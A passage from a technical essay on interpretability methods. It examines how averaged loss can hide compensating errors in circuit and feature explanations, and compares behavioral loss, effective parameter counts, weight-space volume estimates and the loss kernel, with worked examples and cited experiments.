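- In a quarter, −1 becomes 1, the output rises by 2, and the error grows to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss even though half of the outputs have changed. This happens only because the model was already wrong. If the model had not added the extra 2, its error would have been zero, and the same swaps would have raised it to 1.

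Squared error would barely reveal the problem with this hypothesis. The average squared error rises from 4 to 6, while shuffled labels give 55.5, so the hypothesis still recovers 96 percent of the difference between the shuffled-label error and the original error. The post uses artificial examples and makes no claim about how often trained networks behave this way. It recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which exposes the problem immediately.

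*Causal scrubbing* proposes a test that relies on errors averaging out across inputs. When a network stores several features in one neuron, they interfere with one another and cause errors on particular inputs. The test draws the interference from other, random inputs instead. The errors then occur on the wrong examples, but their average effect is about right, so the hypothesis passes. Such an explanation could account for the network's error rate without predicting which inputs cause errors.

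Circuits raise the same problem in a real language model. A circuit is a subset of a network's components thought to perform a particular task. The best-known example, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". To score the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activity and measure what share of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains. That preference is the difference between the two names' logits, the model's raw scores.

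The original evaluation gave the circuit a score of 87 percent. It averaged the preferences over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's, so an excess on one prompt could offset a shortfall on another. If the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 2 and 3, the circuit scores 100 percent overall, but 50 and 300 percent on the individual prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) computed the scores prompt by prompt in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These scores measure preference rather than loss, but the averaging hides the same kind of disagreement.

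Scores on single prompts can be erratic too. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness score of 0.267 on one prompt. The score rose to about 80 as the circuit grew, although a larger circuit should match the model better. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the average and the worst case.

Searching for circuits with low loss makes false explanations more likely, because the search can select components that lower the loss by doing something the full model doesn't do. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows this with small language models in which most weights are zero. A pruning procedure looked for a small set of components that still gave a low loss on a narrow task. When the task was nonsense that the full model had never learned, such as following a sentence about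 a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is", about 30 components were enough for accuracy above 95 percent.

A more realistic task was to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one, and many of the resulting circuits just chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, whereas the full model was right 81 percent of the time. This failure involves new inputs rather than compensation, and comparing outputs only on the pruning prompts would probably have missed it too.

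### Where average loss is the right measure

Loss is the right quantity for studying which solutions training finds, because gradient descent follows the gradient of the average loss and a Bayesian posterior depends on the data only through the total loss. All orientations of the ten-input bottleneck's subspace fit the training data equally well, so λ = 20, which treats the orientation as arbitrary, is the appropriate value for explaining why training produced a projection onto four dimensions. Explaining what one trained copy does with a particular input requires the orientation, and therefore λ = 32.

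When a network trains on small batches, each update can push the weights along a direction that is flat on average, because changes in loss that cancel over the whole training set usually don't cancel within a batch.

Two networks with near-zero training loss make similar predictions on most training examples. Under squared error, if both networks have loss e, the root-mean-square difference between their outputs is at most 2√(2e), or about 0.03 when e is 0.0001. Under cross-entropy, a classifier can choose the wrong class only on examples where its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Two classifiers that each have an average loss of 0.001 are therefore each wrong on at most 0.14 percent of examples and disagree on at most 0.29 percent.

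For a language model with an average loss of 2 or 3 per token, these limits allow any amount of disagreement. A better argument for using loss there is that much of it comes from the unpredictability of text. If the model's predictions are close to the true probabilities, the rise in expected loss is close to the KL divergence, however high the loss is. The correction term, Σ (q − p) log(p/p′), is large only if the change in predictions is aligned with the model's existing errors. A circuit search that minimizes the loss on the true labels favors such changes, so its scores deserve more suspicion than those of an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations, which has no particular tendency to produce them.

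*Causal scrubbing* gives a different reason for using average loss. Part of any network's behavior is noise, and a test that compared complete output distributions would require explaining that noise too. Even a network with random weights would then need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting. This is a fair reason to use the average when explaining why a network's loss is low, but a weaker one when predicting what the network will do, since errors that look like noise on average may still matter on a particular input.

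Many methods already compare outputs, so the objection does not apply to them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components and train the few that matter most on each input to reproduce the original network's output. This comparison does not use labels, so a better prediction on one input cannot offset a worse one on another. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) likewise scores its reconstructions by their KL divergence from the original output distribution.

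The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues starts from weights with nearly the same average loss and measures how the losses on individual examples vary together across those weights. Turning the line in the two-input bottleneck raises the loss on one example as it lowers the loss on the other, giving the two losses a correlation of −1. The method would therefore detect this compensation, which doesn't show in the average loss. It would still miss a shift of probability from one wrong class to another.

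## Defining flatness by outputs, and the limits of doing so

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way to test without labels whether a weight direction affects a network's outputs. Their loss uses the trained network's own outputs as targets, and several later methods have adopted it. Under this loss, improvements on some examples can't cancel out harm to others. But the result depends on which inputs are used, how the distance between outputs is measured, and how much change is tolerated, and the loss still averages over examples. Adam and colleagues instead keep the training loss and record how the losses on individual examples vary together.

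### The trained network as its own target

Write θ* for the trained weights. The behavioral loss of another weight setting θ is

B(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖f(θ, xᵢ) − f(θ*, xᵢ)‖².

Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ that later papers add, but this makes no substantive difference. The loss only measures the region around an existing network, and nobody trains a network on it.

They wanted to count the weights that matter by using the local learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks. Three things stood in the way:

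- Weights with the same average loss can compute different functions.
- The coefficient presupposes a minimum, and many networks stop short of one. If the loss still slopes at θ*, about half of any small ball around θ* has a lower loss than θ* itself. The volume of weights with loss below L(θ*) + ε then doesn't shrink to zero with ε.
- The coefficient describes an infinitely small tolerance. A network trained for a finite time has imperfections that an explanation should be free to ignore.

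The behavioral loss B is never negative and equals zero at θ*, so every network is at a global minimum of its own behavioral loss, even if its training is unfinished or it performs badly. Any other weights with B = 0 give the same output as θ* on every training example, so weights that have the same training loss as θ* but different outputs on those examples have B above zero.

The Hessian simplifies for the same reason. The residual in this loss is F(θ) − F(θ*), which is zero at θ*, so the residual-curvature term vanishes and

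H_B = (1/n) JᵀJ.

Matveev and colleagues point out that under squared error this equals the Gauss-Newton term of the training loss if both losses use the same inputs. A direction v therefore has zero curvature in the behavioral loss only if Jv = 0.

In the two-input bottleneck, turning the line by an angle t from the horizontal gives a behavioral loss of B = ½ sin²t. This loss rises from 0 to 0.5 as the line turns through 90°, while the training loss stays at 0.25.

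The formula also connects flat directions to a network's internal structure. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the activation entering the weight, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the unit the weight feeds. Suppose the third neuron in a layer always equals the sum of the first two on the training inputs. For any unit in the next layer, raising the weights from the first two neurons by t and lowering the weight from the third by t then leaves the unit's input unchanged on those examples. If the next layer has 100 units, this one dependence creates 100 flat directions.

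### Counting weights at a chosen tolerance

To allow for imperfections, Bushnaq and colleagues stop short of the limit and measure the exponent at a tolerance ε. With V_B(ε) as the volume of nearby weights whose behavioral loss is below ε, the coefficient at that scale is

λ_B(ε) = d log V_B(ε) / d log ε,

and the effective parameter count is N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε). If widening the tolerance by one percent enlarges the volume by ten percent, the network has about 20 effective weights. They conjecture that a description of the network free of all redundancy would need this many parameters.

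The paper's example has a single weight and the loss c²w² + w⁴, with c small. The w⁴ term dominates at wide tolerances and the c²w² term at narrow ones, so the effective count depends on the tolerance even in a model with one weight. For c = 0.1, the volume gives an effective count of 0.50 at a tolerance of 1, 0.67 at 0.0002 and 1.00 at 0.00000001. The change happens where the two terms are equal, at a tolerance of about 2c⁴. The paper puts it near c^(1/4), which looks like a mistake.

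They call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest choosing it based on the question being studied. For models trained from several random seeds, for instance, the tolerance could match the variation between seeds.

### What later work kept

Huang and colleagues call the same loss the function-matching loss, and their walks through weight space hold it nearly fixed. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues' method for splitting weights into components, also matches outputs. It uses gradients to estimate which components matter most on each input, and adds penalties to keep each component simple and their sum close to the original weights.

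A direction in weight space can be flat on some inputs and not on others. The paper's example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue along one direction. Moving the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs that use the fact, but removing the weights' component along it should change nothing on other inputs. Some of its experiments also match the network's hidden activations, because a few components can reproduce the right output by a different computation. The method recovered the known components of three toy models with small errors.

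Matveev and colleagues use the behavioral Hessian to define the behavioral recovery rank. They order the Hessian's eigenvectors by curvature and rebuild the trained weights from the top k. The rank is the smallest k that restores a chosen level of performance.

They tested this count on small ReLU student networks trained to imitate a fixed teacher network with ten hidden units. The students had between 3 and 20 hidden units, and each unit added 21 weights. Each extra unit raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it. When they estimated from the data where this rate changed, they got 9.5 units, close to the true ten. Three pruning methods kept more and more weights as the students grew, so the extra redundancy did not lie along individual weights or neurons.

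On handwritten digits, the rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The count also depends on the labels, because outputs determine the order of the directions but a task score, such as test error or accuracy, determines when to stop counting. The digit classifiers reached 95 to 97 percent accuracy, and the thresholds went up to 92 percent, so a rebuilt classifier could meet the threshold while giving different answers from the original on a fair number of images.

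In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of a neighborhood around θ* instead of counting directions. The neighborhood contains all weights that can be reached from θ* in a straight line while the average KL divergence from the original predictions stays below 0.01. They chose KL divergence over loss partly because it constrains behavior much more strongly. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that randomly drawn initial weights have a 1 in 10^(360 million) chance of landing in this neighborhood.

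Over a wide range of cut-offs, this volume grew as the cut-off to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. A transformer always has some directions in weight space that leave its outputs exactly unchanged, for instance within its attention heads, so the exponent can't be taken at face value to mean that every weight affects the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the KL divergence or their Gaussian measure of volume explains the exponent.

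The way the estimator works could also explain the slope. It picks random directions, finds the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the cut-off, and averages rⁿ. Nearly every random direction in 31 million dimensions has some component along which the outputs change, so r grows as the square root of the cut-off and rⁿ as its n/2 power, even if many other directions are perfectly flat. The long flat directions add most of the volume, but a random sample almost never finds them. The paper acknowledges that typical samples greatly underestimate the volume. The slope is therefore weak evidence about how many weights matter.

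### Can the behavioral coefficient be lower?

The earlier model f = w² contradicts Bushnaq and colleagues' claim that the behavioral coefficient is never below the training-loss coefficient, while Watanabe's curve is consistent with the claim. The table shows how far the weight can move from the minimum at a tolerance of 0.0001.

| Model | Loss within tolerance | Outputs within tolerance | λ from loss | λ from outputs |
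|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe's curve | 0.119 | 0.014 | ¼ | ½ |
| f = w², label −1 | 0.010 | 0.119 | ½ | ¼ |

In the w² model, the interval of weights allowed by the loss and the interval allowed by the outputs both shrink to the point w = 0 as the tolerance tightens, but the output interval shrinks more slowly. It is about 12 times as wide as the loss interval at a tolerance of 0.0001, and about 119 times as wide at 0.00000001.

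Expanding the squared error around a minimum with loss L* shows where the difference comes from. If Δ is the change in the output vector, then

L(θ) − L* = (1/n) r·Δ + B(θ).

The rise in training loss is the sum of the behavioral loss B and a second term, which depends on the errors r and can be positive or negative. On Watanabe's curve, this term is negative and nearly cancels B. In the w² model, it is positive and, for small w, far larger than B, because the output is already at its minimum and every change moves it further from the label.

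A weaker inequality does hold. The errors can multiply the effect of a small output change, but r·Δ/n is never larger than 2√(L*B). Keeping the rise in loss below a small ε is therefore guaranteed only if B stays below about ε²/(4L*). Comparing the volumes at these two tolerances gives

λ_B ≥ λ/2.

The w² model reaches this bound. Its minimum loss is 0.5, so a loss tolerance of ε = 0.0001 requires a behavioral tolerance of 0.000000005. Both tolerances then allow the weight to move by 0.01.

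Watanabe's renormalizability condition gives a bound in the other direction. For these two losses, the condition is that the training loss rises by at least a fixed fraction A of the behavioral loss. When this holds, every weight setting whose training loss rises by less than Aε has a behavioral loss below ε, so the behavioral coefficient λ_B is at most λ.

The condition holds for almost all freely varying labels. For these labels, the earlier convexity argument showed that the lowest squared error near a minimum has a finite second derivative with respect to the labels. This means that any small change in outputs raises the loss by at least a certain amount, as the condition requires. So for almost all labels, the inequality is the reverse of the published one. If J also keeps the same rank near the minimum, both coefficients equal half that rank.

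The behavioral loss is still useful because real measurements use a finite tolerance. Take the earlier parabola model with outputs (w, w²/2) and labels at (0, 0.99). The training loss and the behavioral loss both give a coefficient of ½ as the tolerance goes to zero. At a tolerance of 0.01, however, the effective number of weights is 0.54 when computed from the training loss and about 1 when computed from the outputs. The training loss's curvature nearly cancels, which makes it too small to detect at that tolerance, although the outputs change at the normal rate.

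### Where comparing outputs falls short

A behavioral loss depends only on the network's outputs for the inputs in its sample. Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixels were blank in every image of their validation set of handwritten digits. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the outputs on that set. This gave the neighborhood an infinite ordinary volume, which was one reason for weighting it by a Gaussian. Networks that differ in those weights would give different outputs on a new digit with a stray mark in one of those pixels.

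In Huang and colleagues' memory task, every network along the walks had an accuracy above 0.999. But at the end of one walk, the network's memories drifted when it held them for longer than usual. Another network recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its internal state.

Weight decay makes this limit less severe because it pushes unused weights toward zero, so a network trained with it tends to ignore input patterns that never occurred in training. The shape of the neighborhood can also carry information about unseen inputs. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do badly on a hidden set of images while still fitting its training data. Its neighborhood was smaller than a normal classifier's, even when they measured it on ordinary training images on which the two classifiers behaved alike.

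The choice of distance matters too. Bushnaq and colleagues require only that the distance be zero when all outputs agree and positive otherwise, and they suggest KL divergence for language models. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in a million, and a weight change raises that word's raw score by 1. Half the squared distance between the old and new scores is 0.5, but the KL divergence is about 0.0000007. The squared distance is large even though the model will almost never produce the word before or after the change.

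The most likely word can change even when KL divergence is small. If two words have probabilities 0.501 and 0.499 and a weight change swaps these probabilities, the divergence is only 0.000008, but a system that always picks the most likely word now picks the other one. Near θ*, KL divergence and squared distance between probabilities differ by at most a constant factor as long as no probability is zero, so they give the same limiting coefficient, but at a working tolerance they can rank weight directions quite differently.

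Results can also depend on the tolerance. Matveev and colleagues found a clear bend at the teacher's width when they used moderate tolerances. When they tightened the allowed test error to 0.01, the rank kept growing past that width, probably because many directions with small curvature began to matter.

The number of directions that count as flat can also depend on how the weights express the function. Suppose a single ReLU unit has incoming weight w, outgoing weight u and an input of 1, so its output is uw for positive w. When both weights are 1, the one direction that changes the output has curvature 2 and involves both weights equally. When w = 10 and u = 0.1, the function is the same, but the curvature is about 100 and the direction lies almost entirely along u. The rank of the behavioral Hessian is 1 in both cases, and the limiting coefficient is also unchanged. However, the ordering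 of directions by curvature can change, as can the number that fall below a fixed cut-off.

Large changes on rare inputs can still have little effect on the behavioral loss because it is an average. The sample for Pythia contained 10,926 tokens, so an average divergence of 0.01 allows a total of about 109. Predictions at ten tokens could each diverge by 10, enough to take a word from near certainty to a probability of about 0.00005, while every other prediction stayed the same. Replacing the average with the largest change on any input would detect these changes, but one unusual input could then make almost every direction look important.

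The behavioral loss also makes the original network's mistakes part of the target. Bushnaq and colleagues mention transformers trained on modular addition that improve when researchers remove certain parts. Because the loss counts this improvement as a departure from the original network, Bushnaq and colleagues rely on the tolerance to allow it.

But a tolerance on behavioral loss only limits how much the outputs change, and removing noise can change them more than removing something useful. Suppose a network's predictions contain random errors of ±0.1, and the network also follows a useful rule that shifts its output by 1 on one input in 200. Removing the noise gives a behavioral loss of 0.005, and deleting the rule gives 0.0025, so any tolerance that allows removing the noise also allows deleting the rule. Training loss would fall in the first case and rise in the second. Behavioral loss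 avoids compensation by ignoring the labels, but without them it can't distinguish improvements from damage.

### Losses that vary together

To build the loss kernel, Adam and colleagues sample many weight settings near the trained network, favoring those with low average loss, and compute the loss on every example at each one. The kernel is the table of covariances

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

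where z and z′ are two examples and w varies over the sampled weights. A positive entry means that the same weight changes tend to raise or lower both losses. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns the entries into correlations.

Compensation appears in this table as negative entries off the diagonal. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual losses, and the sum of all the entries is the variance of the total loss. If the individual losses vary a lot but the total hardly does, negative entries must make up the difference. In the two-input bottleneck, with every angle of the line equally likely, each example's loss has a variance of 1/32 and the two losses have a covariance of −1/32, so the four entries sum to zero.

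The diagonal alone can also give a warning. As Adam and colleagues note, its sum over the training set estimates a standard quantity in singular learning theory. When the best weight setting is unique and has positive curvature, Watanabe gives a formula for the sum's large-sample value. For the parabola model with labels centred at (0, h), this value is 1/(1 − h), which rises from 1 at h = 0 to 10 at h = 0.9, where nine tenths of the loss curvature has cancelled. On Watanabe's curve, where all of it cancels, the sum grows as the cube root of the number of examples. These values hold for a Bayesian posterior, but the experiments sample from a flatter distribution that a penalty keeps close to the trained weights.

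The first experiment used a small transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. If each task used its own weights, changing one set would not affect the other task's losses, and covariances between tasks would be zero. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 problems. Covariances between tasks clustered tightly around zero, and those within a task were much larger. A map of the correlations showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero. In 93.1 percent of comparisons, a related score based on how much each problem's loss rose during sampling ranked a random problem from one task above a random problem from the other.

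This is good evidence that the kernel finds separate mechanisms. It provides little evidence about compensation, because the network answered every training problem correctly, so there was hardly any loss left for a weight change to reduce.

They ran a larger test on Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and computed correlations among 10,000 validation images. Images whose losses varied together often shared a color, texture, shape or subject. They were also more likely than chance to belong to nearby categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The map separated animals from objects, with smaller groups inside them, such as dogs, birds and insects.

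In another experiment relevant to rare-input changes, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and trained the classifier until it converged. The variance of the loss averaged 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for normal ones, and a mislabelled image had a higher variance than a normal one 95.8 percent of the time. A thousand images barely affect the average over a training set of more than a million, but each has its own entry on the kernel's diagonal. The kernel therefore keeps information that both the average training loss and the behavioral loss dilute.

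The results depend on a sampling setting called γ, which controls how strongly the samples stay near the trained weights. Images with correlated losses tended to match in color at low values of γ and in meaning at high values. The kernel became stable once γ was between 900 and 1,500. Images with the same label can also appear related simply because random changes to the final layer move all their losses together. After ten sampling steps, the team could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network, so they removed links between images of the same class before drawing their maps.

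The sampling also does not hold the average loss fixed. In the ImageNet run, a rise of 0.05 in average loss made a weight setting less likely by a factor of only 2.7. Many of the sampled changes therefore raise the loss on several images at once, which produces positive correlations unrelated to compensation. The published analyses focus on such positive correlations. Comparing the variance of the total loss with the sum of the variances of the individual losses would measure compensation.

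The kernel still misses shifts of probability between wrong classes, because it records only one number per example. Recording every class's probability would reveal these shifts, but for ImageNet this means storing 1,000 numbers per image.
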